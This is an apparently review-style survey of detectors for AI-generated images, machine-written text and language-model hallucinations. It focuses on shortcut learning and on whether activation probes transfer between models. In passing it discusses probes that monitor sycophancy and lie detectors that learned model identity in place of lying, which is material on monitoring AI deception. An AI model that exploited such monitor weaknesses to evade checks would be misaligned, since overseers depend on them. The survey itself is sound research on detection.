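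The audit then tested six published detectors with six transformations: two forms of compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to greyscale. All six detectors showed bias. AIDE's scores moved towards "real" as compression increased, yet its accuracy rose on one pair of test sets, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement. B-Free had been trained on photographs paired with closely matching generated versions to prevent shortcuts. On the same pair of test sets, its scores barely moved under light and moderate JPEG compression, but rotating the images shifted them. Matching the two classes removes the differences that researchers have thought of, but others can remain.

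Some of the other source-specific patterns come from the generator itself. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, traced part of the detectors' failure on new generators to patterns they had learned from the random noise with which a diffusion model starts. Equalising file formats would not have fixed this problem. The researchers searched for starting noise that led the generator to produce images the detector misclassified, and added those images to the training data. The retrained detectors did significantly better on unfamiliar generators. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found a similar problem with partly edited pictures, where most detectors respond to a by-product that the generating software leaves across the whole image and largely miss the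 generated content.

### A test on scientific figures

Recent generators can produce diagrams and charts that look suitable for a research paper. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,965 figures from published papers and used Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 to generate 150,807 counterparts from the same papers' text and figures. They converted all the images to PNG and resized each generated figure to match the original, so detectors could not rely on simple differences in file format or image size, as they could in GenImage.

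Of nine existing detectors used without further training, the best caught only 15% of the generated figures and five caught fewer than 3%. The detectors correctly classified nearly all real figures as real. The researchers then trained the detectors on figures from one or both generators. The table gives the results for Effort, the most accurate detector overall after training on both.

| Effort trained on figures from | Real figures passed | Nano Banana figures caught | GPT figures caught |
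|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 99.72% | 97.57% | 28.40% |
| GPT | 99.92% | 51.95% | 98.99% |
| Both | 98.30% | 92.63% | 95.81% |

When trained on Nano Banana's figures, the nine detectors averaged 83.3% on that model's figures and 48.7% on GPT's. When trained on GPT's figures, they averaged 87.5% on GPT's and 26.1% on Nano Banana's.

These shares were measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so part of the fall may be due to calibration. Effort flagged almost no real figures, and a lower threshold might have caught many more GPT figures without many more false alarms. Another detector, NPR, caught 87.7% of GPT figures after training on Nano Banana alone, but it also flagged about a third of the real figures, so its catch rate alone overstates how well it transferred. The detectors may also have learned a shortcut from the processing, because only the generated figures were resized to match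 an original, and resizing can leave its own traces.

Training on both generators mostly closed the gap for Effort, though another detector still caught only 11.6% of Nano Banana figures. The data set has no third generator, so it can't be used to test whether a detector trained on two would recognise figures from a new one. Even after training on both, Effort's average accuracy over the three groups fell from 95.6% to 71.6% when Hu and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 95.

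In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to rely on adding generators. They argue that images from several generators still cover only a small part of the possible output, because researchers tend to use each generator with fixed prompts and default settings. Using only Stable Diffusion 1.4, they adjusted the generator's internal weights to produce realistic images that the detector got wrong. Retraining a ResNet50 detector on these images raised its balanced accuracy by an average of 14.6 points across seven benchmarks, most of whose images came from other sources. The detector could therefore learn something from one generator that transferred to other sources, but ordinary samples had not been varied enough to teach it. If the same is true of falsehoods, a detector may gain more from varied errors by one model than from similar errors by many.

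### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have worked better on new models, at least in tests that keep the kind of writing the same. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used HC3, a collection of questions that each have one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT. They matched the human and machine answers by length so that classifiers couldn't rely on ChatGPT's tendency to write longer answers. They trained five small language models as classifiers, and the best, RoBERTa, reached an AUROC of 0.9994 on held-out answers.

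Five models that had contributed nothing to the training data each wrote 200 test answers to questions from the collection. They were two Llama models, two Qwen models and TinyLlama, all from 2023 or 2024. RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on these answers without retraining. This drop is hardly larger than the one Obeso and colleagues measured for falsehood detectors. The scores of simpler classifiers dropped more. One that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) scored 0.992 on answers from the Llama 2 model it had trained on but 0.818 on answers from Llama 3.1.

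However, the human answers in both the tests and the training data came from the same collection, HC3. A detector could do well by learning what HC3's human answers look like and flagging everything else. Results on a second collection, ELI5, suggest that the DeBERTa classifier did something like this. It scored 0.923 on HC3 questions answered by the smaller Qwen model, but between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5, whichever model had written the machine answers. It also rated ELI5's human answers 0.85 on average, where 1 means certainly machine-written.

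DeBERTa's score probably fell because it had learned some peculiarity of the human texts as HC3 presents them. The change of subject can't explain the drop, because ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum that also supplied more than two-thirds of HC3. RoBERTa's score fell much less, to 0.858 on ELI5 answers by the smaller Qwen model, which Baidya and colleagues found the hardest to detect.

*TSM-Bench*, the Wikipedia study by Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), shows how much the writing task affects detection when the model stays the same. Earlier benchmarks mostly used general instructions, such as a request to write an article about machine learning, but Wikipedia editors are more likely to want help with a specific task. The researchers therefore had six models write opening paragraphs for new sections, continue paragraphs a person had begun, summarise articles and rewrite biased sentences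 neutrally, in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four ready-made detectors scored above 93% on general articles by GPT-4o but between 47% and 73% on its text for these tasks.

The researchers also trained a classifier on each task and tested it on the others. GPT-4o wrote all the machine text in this comparison, so only the task changed. In English, average accuracy across tasks was 72.1% for summaries, 60.5% for opening paragraphs, and close to 50%, the level of guessing, for the other two tasks. Classifiers trained and tested on the same task had usually scored between 80% and 92%, except on single sentences. If the classifiers learned features specific to GPT-4o's writing, those features depended heavily on the task.

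The kind of training text also made a difference. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia tasks averaged 89.7% across English test sets that included general articles, news and reviews. Classifiers trained on text from general prompts never exceeded 73.3% on the Wikipedia tasks. Quaremba and colleagues examined which parts of a text influenced the verdict and found that a classifier trained on general Wikipedia articles relied heavily on section formatting, such as the symbols "==" and "#". These symbols separated human from machine text so well that learning subtler features would have done little to improve the classifier's performance in training.

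### Methods that need no training

If training is what ties a detector to its source, a method without any training might escape the problem. Most methods of this kind measure how predictable a text is to some language model. The basic quantity is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the measuring model gives to each one. Perplexity is low when every token is easy to predict. With a small version of GPT-2 as the measuring model, the median for human answers in HC3 was 44, and for ChatGPT's answers it was 11. Across several measuring models and both of their collections, Baidya and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93 from perplexity alone.

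Trained classifiers did better than this on familiar material, but less clearly so on new material. After training on HC3, RoBERTa scored 0.974 on ELI5, well above the perplexity methods, while DeBERTa (0.876) and a classifier using more than sixty style features (0.863) scored slightly below them. On the Wikipedia tasks, methods without training averaged between 51% and 65%, far behind classifiers trained for the same task but not clearly behind those trained for a different one.

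Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, consider methods of this type more general because trained classifiers tend to overfit. But in their tests, the share of machine-written essays that these methods caught varied greatly depending on which model wrote the essays. The table shows this share at a false positive rate of 1%. The first method uses the average probability of the tokens, and the second, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models.

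| Essays written by | Average probability | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | 46.3% | 94.9% |
| ChatGPT | 68.6% | 97.5% |
| ChatGLM | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Dolly | 20.7% | 73.9% |
| Claude | 12.4% | 44.6% |

Binoculars caught an average of 5.3% of machine-written short answers to factual questions. A detector that isn't trained on examples can't overfit to their peculiarities, but it still relies on an assumption about how machines write, which fits some models better than others.

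A small amount of training on one model's text sometimes improved detection of other models' text. Wu and colleagues added a correction step to the average-probability method and fitted it to essays by GPT4All. The average catch rate over the five models in the table rose from 48.2% to 81.9%, and the rate for Claude rose from 12.4% to 35.0%. But the same step lowered Binoculars' catch rate for Claude from 44.6% to 38.1%, so the effect depends on what the method measured to begin with.

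Using predictability to detect falsehoods carries an extra risk because, as Itkin's experiment showed, predictability reflects who wrote a text as well as whether the text is right.

### Does the comparison hold for falsehoods?

Forgery detectors are meant to identify who or what made something, so any trace of a generator is legitimate evidence. A falsehood detector has to judge whether a statement is true, and the same model writes both true and false statements. If a model often uses certain phrases, it presumably does so both when it is right and when it is wrong. Such a general fingerprint cannot separate true statements from false ones unless authorship correlates with the label in the training data.

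How much authorship can help is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector recognises one writer, flags everything by that writer and ignores the content. Let a be that writer's share of all the false statements in the data and b its share of all the true ones. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = ½ + ½(a − b)

If a model wrote all the false statements and people wrote all the true ones, a is 1, b is 0 and the AUROC is 1.0. If the model wrote the same share of the false statements as of the true ones, the AUROC is 0.5. In the earlier example of two models with different error rates, the second model wrote 50 of the 60 false answers and 50 of the 140 true ones, so a is 0.83, b is 0.36 and the AUROC is 0.74. Whether authorship is a shortcut therefore depends on how researchers built the data set.

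| Training data | Does the writer predict the label? |
|---|---|
| People wrote the true statements and a model wrote the false ones | Completely |
| Several models wrote both kinds, but some made more errors | Partly |
| One model wrote everything and annotators marked its errors | No |
| One model wrote everything, with instructions to be honest or to lie | No, but the instruction does |
| A second model inserted errors into correct passages | Yes, because its wording appears only in the false versions |

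The conversations that Xie and colleagues used belong in the first row, as does much of HaluEval, a widely used collection of hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. RAGTruth belongs in the second row when researchers pool its six models. Tests for lying can belong there too if some models lie more than others, and at least one lie detector has learned to recognise the models instead of the lies. Obeso and colleagues' data belong in the third row because, for each detector, one model wrote all the text and the labels were added afterwards. The failures of image detectors are therefore a poor guide to that study's main results.

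The experiment by Ricker and colleagues supports this distinction, because their classifier depended on compression only when compression matched the label. The support is indirect, since they varied how images were processed rather than who wrote statements. A direct test would train two falsehood detectors using the same questions and writing models, with authorship predicting the label in only one of the training sets, and compare the detectors on statements from a new model.

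When authorship does predict the label, a classifier is likely to use it, because authorship is often easier to detect than falsehood. RoBERTa separated ChatGPT's answers from human ones with an AUROC of 0.9994, while the falsehood detectors discussed so far mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on long answers, even on familiar material. Training favors the features that reduce errors fastest, so a classifier that has learned a strong source cue may gain little from learning the weaker signs of falsehood.

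Having one model write everything solves only part of the problem, because a model's style depends on its instructions as well as its weights. In the fourth row of the table, GPT-4o's summaries and its neutral rewrites differed enough that a classifier trained on one kind of text did poorly on others. Asking a model to write something false may likewise change the style of the false half of the data.

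Even without such instructions, a detector may learn signs of error specific to one model. Suppose a model adds a page number to citations it invents but usually omits one from citations it has stored correctly. A detector trained on that model's natural errors could learn to flag page numbers. Because page numbers would be a valid sign of falsehood for that model, balancing true and false statements from the same model would not remove the pattern. The detector would then flag every citation, real or invented, from a second model that always gives page numbers.

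A general fingerprint can also harm a falsehood detector without separating true statements from false ones, because a new model's style may shift all its scores and make the old threshold wrong. This shift can be large in text detectors. When RoBERTa moved from HC3 to ELI5, its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974, but its accuracy at the usual threshold fell from 97% to 80%, as the average score of human answers rose from 0.06 to 0.41. A falsehood detector that behaved like this would flag many more true statements from a new model, even though its AUROC would change little.

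In other respects, falsehood detectors have two advantages over forgery detectors. Developers of image generators try to make the output look like photographs, and when they succeed, they remove the evidence that forgery detectors depend on. A wrong date is still wrong when a more fluent model writes it, so a detector that compares statements with stored facts can still look for a mismatch. Researchers can also get true and false examples from a single source, as in the third row of the table. They can't do this with images, because a generator never produces a real photograph. The nearest equivalent is the close matching used for B-Free, which still left some bias.

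The cross-model results suggest that falsehood detectors have so far relied little on model-specific signs of error, although Mrykhin and Malykh found some dependence on the source. But all the writing models in those tests produce text in much the same way, one token at a time, and most are several years old or fairly small. The universal image detectors also did well on GANs they had not trained on, but those results were no guide to how they would do on diffusion models.

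## Whether the detector reads the text or the writing model's activations

Studies disagree about how much worse falsehood detectors do on a new model's answers. The detectors of Obeso and colleagues typically lost 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three well-known types of probe on the activations of one model with about 8 billion parameters and applied them to two other models of that size. The probes did well on the model they were trained on, but on the other two their AUROC fell close to 0.5, which is chance level.

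These results are compatible because the two groups tested different kinds of transfer. Obeso and colleagues passed every answer through one reading model, so the probe always received that model's activations. Deng and colleagues took a probe trained on Llama's activations and applied it to Qwen's, computed while Qwen processed its own answers. Researchers call both procedures cross-model transfer, but only the second tests whether a probe works on the activations of a model it wasn't trained on.

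### A probe turned the wrong way

A probe has one weight for each number in a model's activations. Nothing in training makes the 700th number in one model mean the same as the 700th in another. Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that even models with activations of the same length can use different coordinates.

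Suppose model A's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, and the second is 1 for sport and −1 for science. Model B's activations contain the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) in model A becomes (−y, x) in model B.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False, about sport | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| False, about science | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
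| True, about sport | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| True, about science | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

A probe trained on model A would learn the weights (1, 0), so it would score each statement by its first number. In model A, both false statements score above both true ones, and the AUROC is 1.0. In model B, the first number depends only on the statement's subject. Across the four pairings of a false statement with a true one, the false one scores higher once, lower once and ties twice, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B's second number still distinguishes true from false, and a probe with the weights (0, 1) would separate its statements perfectly.

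This cannot happen with a fixed reading model. Model A processes every sentence, whoever wrote it, so the first number in its activations still depends on whether the sentence is false. The probe's weights therefore apply to the right numbers, though the probe can still fail for other reasons.

### Undoing the rotation

If coordinates were the only obstacle, researchers could fix a transplanted probe by turning it to match. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tried this on six models from four families. They gave two models the same 600 ordinary sentences, without any labels, and looked for the rotation R that minimises

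Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, each measured from its model's average. A probe with weights w on the old model becomes a probe with weights Rw on the new one. In the example, R turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the probe that model B needs.

One task was to tell true from false statements in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The rotated probe reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for a probe of the same type trained on the new model. Another type of probe trained on the new model did better still. All the models read the same statements, so only the activations changed, and the rotated probe kept most of its ability to tell true from false.

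More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences better than a rotation did, but the probes transferred less well through them. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions in which ordinary text hardly varies. A flexible map shrinks those directions because they contribute little to the fit, but a probe may depend on them.

Rotation worked less well for predicting sycophancy, defined here as whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one type of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Much of the drop occurred because the models changed their answers on different questions. A hallucination probe moved to a new model could fail in the same way if it had learned which questions the old model gets wrong.

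Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each example by its angles to a shared set of examples, usually 300, which they call anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

and rotating both lists leaves it unchanged. A probe trained on these angles in one model can therefore run on the angles in another, even if their activations differ in length. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original margin over chance on average, but results varied widely by task. In predicting which answer to a two-option exam question was correct, the AUROC went from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA it dropped from 0.891 to 0.725, even though probes trained on the target models could predict the correct option well.

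### Comparing a translated probe with an outside reader

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, trained a probe on the activations of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then used unlabelled answers to fit a map from the activations of each of five other such models to LLaVA's. With these maps, the probe picked out hallucinated words with an average AUROC of about 0.91. An earlier alignment method reached only 0.52 on the one target model where it could be applied, so a poor map can leave a good probe near chance.

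The translated probe had a high AUROC but a more modest F1 score, because only about one word in twelve was hallucinated. On a Qwen model whose labels the researchers had withheld, its F1 score was 47.8 out of 100, while a shared reading model with 27 billion parameters scored 64.5 on the same answers. The reading model had an advantage because it was much larger and had trained on labelled answers from five models instead of one. But even before that training, it scored 52.4 when simply asked to find the errors.

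*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) found little sign that a reading model is worse than a probe on the writing model's own activations at locating the word where a hallucination begins, even though those activations could carry signs of guessing that never reach the text. The study compared Mistral's own activations with those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size, as it read Mistral's answers. The best classifier on SmolLM2's activations had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own and 0.005 for random guessing. However, two of the five classifier designs did better on Mistral's own activations, and the test contained only 57 hallucination starting points. All the classifiers were trained on Mistral's answers, so the experiment did not test whether they work on other models' answers.

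### What CHORD carried over

Deng and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on a new model's activations without any examples from that model. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their seven benchmarks covered factual questions, conversation, mathematics, programming and software tool use.

Before building the detector, which they published in October 2026, they looked for something in the activations that would transfer. One candidate was the relation between two tokens t and u in an answer,

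R(t, u) = exp(−|t − u| / τ) · ‖hₜ − hᵤ‖

where hₜ and hᵤ are the tokens' activations and τ sets how quickly the relation fades as the tokens get further apart in the text. They used these relations as weights for averaging the activations of several tokens near the end of an answer, and trained a small network on the averages. They did the same with relations between layers, between blocks of the activations, and between all three at once.

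For five pairs of models, the study measured how well each network worked on the new model. It also found each example's ten most similar examples under each model and counted how many the two lists shared. Random lists would share about 0.2% of their examples.

| What the detector used | Similar examples shared | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 3–11% | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 10–24% | 0.56–0.60 |
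| Relations between tokens | 17–30% | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks | 7–21% | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three together | 15–30% | 0.69–0.73 |
| Perplexity | not applicable | about 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | not applicable | about 0.75 |

Relations clearly helped, but the reason is less clear. A rotation leaves the distance between two tokens unchanged, but the averages consist of activations and would rotate with them. Models that process the same text also can't differ only by a rotation, because every example would then have the same neighbours in each model. Here each model processed its own answers, so the low overlap in neighbours reflects differences in wording as well as in coordinates. Greater overlap also doesn't reliably mean better detection, as the rows for layers and blocks show.

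CHORD, the full detector, learns which relations matter instead of using a fixed formula. It takes the activations at three late tokens in the answer and three middle layers, which gives nine lists of numbers. It pads shorter lists to 8,192 numbers with zeros spread evenly through the list, which makes the sizes match across models but does not align the coordinates. It then cuts each list into 64 blocks and treats each block as a point in a graph, giving 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 points with a link between every pair. Each link records how far apart two points are in layer, token and block, and how similar their contents are. A network with an attention mechanism updates each point using the others and their links, then combines all the points into one score.

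A detector trained on several models in the ordinary way could still rely on the peculiarities of each. To discourage this, CHORD's training procedure repeatedly sets one source model aside, tries an update on the rest, and favours updates that also improve detection on the model set aside. For the final test, the researchers withheld a whole model family, so a detector tested on Qwen models, for instance, had trained only on Llama and Ministral models.

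Averaged over the eight models and seven benchmarks, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Detector | Average AUROC on withheld families |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD with ordinary training | 0.727 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.715 |
| CHORD without the attention mechanism | 0.708 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 |
| Four earlier trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 |

InterrogateLLM, which needs no training, has a model reconstruct the question from the answer and compares the result with the real question. CHORD beat it and every other method in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest average margin was on programming problems (0.734 against 0.694). Removing either of CHORD's two main components reduced its performance to about that of InterrogateLLM.

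The four earlier detectors worked better when Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the benchmark. Trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, they averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. This suggests that mismatched activations caused much of their failure on new model families, although the training data also differed between the two experiments.

Changing the subject area of the questions can cause a similar collapse in detector performance, even within a single model. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that one model's AUROC was 0.783 when the subject area stayed the same and 0.563 when it changed, a drop that differences between models' activation coordinates cannot explain. CHORD's main test does not cover a change of both model and subject area, since the withheld model families answered questions from the same seven benchmarks used in training.

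### Scores with no weights to move

Perplexity and semantic entropy avoid the problem of transferring a detector between models because they use the writing model's own probabilities or repeated answers, with no weights fitted to another model. A token probability of 0.9 means the same thing for Llama and Qwen, at least as a measure of how likely the model is to choose that token.

Both scores measure confidence, which is a weakness because a model can be confident in a false statement. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided in 1957 and gives the token "1957" a probability of 0.95. The perplexity at that token is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. In a true sentence, the same model might give "judges" and "justices" a probability of 0.5 each, for a perplexity of 2. Perplexity would then rank the correct wording as more suspicious than the wrong date. Mrykhin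 and Malykh also note that improbable tokens may reflect variation in wording and grammar as well as doubt about meaning.

Semantic entropy mostly avoids the false alarm over wording, but it also misses the wrong date if the model gives that date every time. A trained detector could catch that error if its reading model has more accurate information than the writing model.

Thresholds set on one model can also work poorly on another. Shi and colleagues set thresholds for three token-probability scores on LLaVA's answers and reused them for the other models. On the held-out Qwen model, the three scores had F1 values between 19 and 23, less than half the translated probe's F1.

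### Adding the identity of the tokens

A model might split its probability between "big" and "small" or between "big" and "huge". The probabilities could be identical in both cases, but only the choice between "big" and "small" changes the factual claim. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate GURI, a detector that takes both the probabilities and the candidate words as input.

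For each token of an answer, GURI receives the ten most probable tokens and their probabilities. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so GURI splits every candidate again with one shared tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed code of random numbers. The same word therefore has the same code whichever model it came from. A trained network combines the codes with the probabilities and scores the whole answer. Codes that carried information about meaning did no better than random ones. GURI needs no activations, so it can also run on closed models if the provider shares the top candidates and their probabilities.

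The researchers trained GURI on one of three open models and tested it on the other two, using three sets of questions. Only the writing model changed in each of the 18 transfers. GURI beat the target model's own confidence in 17 of them, even though the researchers had used labelled answers to pick the best of several simple confidence measures for each target. LOS-Net, a similar detector without token identities, did so in seven. The exception for GURI was the transfer from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. GURI scored 0.497 there and 0.689 in the reverse direction, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

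The target model's own confidence averaged 0.623 across HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the two sets in which models answered from memory.

| What changed between training and test | GURI's average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.822 |
| Data set | 0.733 |
| Writing model | 0.698 |
| Both | 0.621 |

When both the model and the dataset changed, trained detectors did no better than the target model's own confidence. Detectors transferred to or from the third dataset, in which models received a supporting passage, did worse. They averaged 0.529 with the same model and 0.510 with a different one, compared with 0.591 for confidence.

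Changing the writing model reduced GURI's performance more than switching between the two similar data sets did. The earlier experiments with detectors that work on finished text did not show this pattern. One likely reason is that GURI gets its evidence from the writing model itself, so a new writer changes both the text and how the probabilities behave, even though the word codes stay the same.

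Some of GURI's success may also come from recognising refusals. In that study, an answer counted as true only if it contained the reference answer, so "I don't know" usually counted as a hallucination. Deng and colleagues counted the same reply as truthful. A detector that had learned to recognise refusals could do well on new models in either study, but it would mislabel those replies if it were trained on one study's labels and tested on the other's.

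### What a failed transplant shows

When a probe trained on one model scores 0.5 on another, its weights do not fit the second model's activations. The probe cannot be reused on that model, but its failure is not evidence that the two models' falsehoods have nothing in common. In the example, the probe fails even though model A and model B represent falsehood equally well.

Passing the new model's text through the old reading model is a better test of whether the falsehoods share features. If the probe now works, the earlier failure came from moving it to the new model's activations. If it still fails, the new errors may be different in kind, or the reading model may lack the knowledge needed to detect them. A second reading model with that knowledge could help separate these explanations.

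Success with a fixed reading model shows that one model's activations can help separate true from false text written by several models, but not that the writing models represent falsehood in similar ways, because the detector never receives their activations. Alpman and Altun's rotated probes are better evidence of similar representations, at least for statements that every model read in the same wording. The drop that Bakker and Louizos report on TruthfulQA suggests that the similarity is incomplete, or that angles to a few hundred anchors do not capture all of it.

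## Whether prompted fabrications resemble natural errors

Researchers asked models to write many of the falsehoods used to train detectors. If these differ from the mistakes that models make unprompted, a detector could learn to recognise the requested falsehoods and miss the errors that users encounter.

*Fact over Fiction* (2026) reports that machine translation researchers raised the same worry in 2023, arguing that artificial errors differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems actually make. Belikova and Rykov now classify benchmarks as natural, synthetic (with deliberately created errors), or semi-natural, which fall in between.

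### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the best-known synthetic collection, *HaluEval*, from 30,000 examples in three existing data sets: questions from HotpotQA, conversations from OpenDialKG and news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and some background information, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the background information or misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT wrote two false answers this way and was then prompted to choose the more plausible one.

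The true answers came from the original data sets, which date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's answers and OpenDialKG's replies, and news staff wrote the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. In all 30,000 pairs, a person wrote the true text and ChatGPT wrote the false one, so authorship predicts the label completely, much as JPEG compression did in GenImage.

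The shortest answers leave little room for style. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the true answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's is "Labour Party". But the prompt allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the true one, and dialogue replies and summaries leave far more room for a writer's style.

The procedure also shaped the errors. Because ChatGPT had the right answer in its prompt, it could produce near misses, such as US Highway 70 for US Highway 60. A model that has never stored the road's number would be less likely to guess so close a number. Another of the four patterns is an answer that is too general or too specific. "A road in Kentucky" would fit that pattern and count as a hallucination even though it is true. A classifier trained on such examples may partly learn to flag vagueness.

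### An almost perfect score

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to find hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. Its F1 score was 99.6% on HaluEval's questions. It was 67.1% on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+, a benchmark that the researchers built from three models' unprompted answers. (A caption in the paper gives the range for natural errors as 66 to 69%, but the scores that round to 69% belong to prompted judges, which had no fine-tuning.)

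Chen and colleagues trained and tested on each benchmark's own examples, so these figures don't show whether a detector trained on prompted fabrications fails on natural errors. They show that HaluEval is easy for a classifier trained on HaluEval. Chen and colleagues name training on one benchmark and testing on another as future work.

F1 also exaggerates the difference, because it tends to fall when falsehoods are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are false, compared with about 35% in TRIVIA+ and, judging by the published scores, 18% in the RAGTruth test set. Balanced accuracy does not depend on these proportions, and Chen and colleagues report the precision, recall and accuracy needed to calculate it for both the trained classifier and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged the answers without training on the benchmarks.

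| Benchmark | Errors | Trained classifier, F1 | Trained classifier, balanced accuracy | Untrained judge, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 0.671 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The untrained judge did about as well on natural errors as on ChatGPT's fabrications, so the fabrications are no more obviously false than the natural errors. Only the classifier trained on other HaluEval examples detected the fabrications easily. It must have learned something they share that a judge checking for factual mistakes does not use, most likely signs that ChatGPT wrote them.

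Other differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the gap. HaluEval supplied 20,000 question-answering examples, against 989 for RAGTruth and 3,224 for TRIVIA+. Its documents average 344 characters, while those in TRIVIA+ average 9,300. The trained classifier's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 72.5% for documents under 1,000 characters and 50.4% for those over 5,000. Short documents therefore helped, but even 72.5% is far below 99.6%. A cleaner test of authorship would be to have ChatGPT reword HaluEval's true answers and check whether the classifier starts to flag them.

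### Falsehoods that change the subject

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, December 2025) shows that synthetic falsehoods can also differ greatly from one another. Sinha tested a detector that combines three scores for how closely an answer matches its source documents: how similar their embeddings are, whether the documents entail the answer, and whether the answer's words have close counterparts in the documents. On each data set, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the hallucinations and recorded how many faithful answers the detector also flagged.

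| Data set | Source of the false text | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's own errors in biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models' own errors | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT's fabrications on request | 100% |

The detector could use relevance as a shortcut to tell the swapped answers from the others without checking any facts. An answer to another question has little to do with the documents, even if both questions are on the same broad subject.

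Sinha contrasts synthetic with real hallucinations but counts HaluEval, a synthetic data set, as real. When HaluEval is counted as synthetic, both the best and the worst results come from synthetic data sets. The study therefore shows that similarity to the source is a poor test of any falsehood that stays on the subject, not that natural errors are harder to detect than requested ones. Sinha attributes the plausibility of ChatGPT's falsehoods to training on human feedback, but a simpler explanation is that Li and colleagues asked for plausible answers and kept the most plausible ones.

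This result also helps explain the classifier's 99.6% score. If HaluEval's false answers resemble the documents as closely as the true ones do, the classifier probably did not succeed by detecting a change of subject. Sinha's experiment also doesn't test transfer, because each data set had its own threshold.

### Shortcuts among natural errors

Collecting natural errors removes the link between the label and an instruction to lie, but the label can still be linked to other things, such as the task. The natural errors in *RAGTruth* (2024) come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. The models hallucinated much more often on the data task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that 86% of the smaller Llama 2 model's responses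 to that task contained hallucinations, against 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

They then wrote a one-line detector that flags every response to the data task and no others. Its AUROC was 0.712. The leading method at the time, ReDeEP, which examines how a model balances the supplied documents against its stored knowledge, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version.

The formula that gave the AUROC of a detector that only recognises the writer works equally well with the task in the writer's place. In the test set, the data task supplied about 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others, so

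AUROC = ½ + ½(0.54 − 0.12) = 0.71

This calculation uses only the task each response belongs to. When Dubanowska and colleagues scored ReDeEP within each task, which makes the shortcut useless, its AUROC was 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395, worse than guessing, for the data task. They also found that a simple probe on the model's activations could identify the data task perfectly, probably because only its prompts use JSON, a format for structured data. A detector that reads activations can therefore use the shortcut even without being given the task label.

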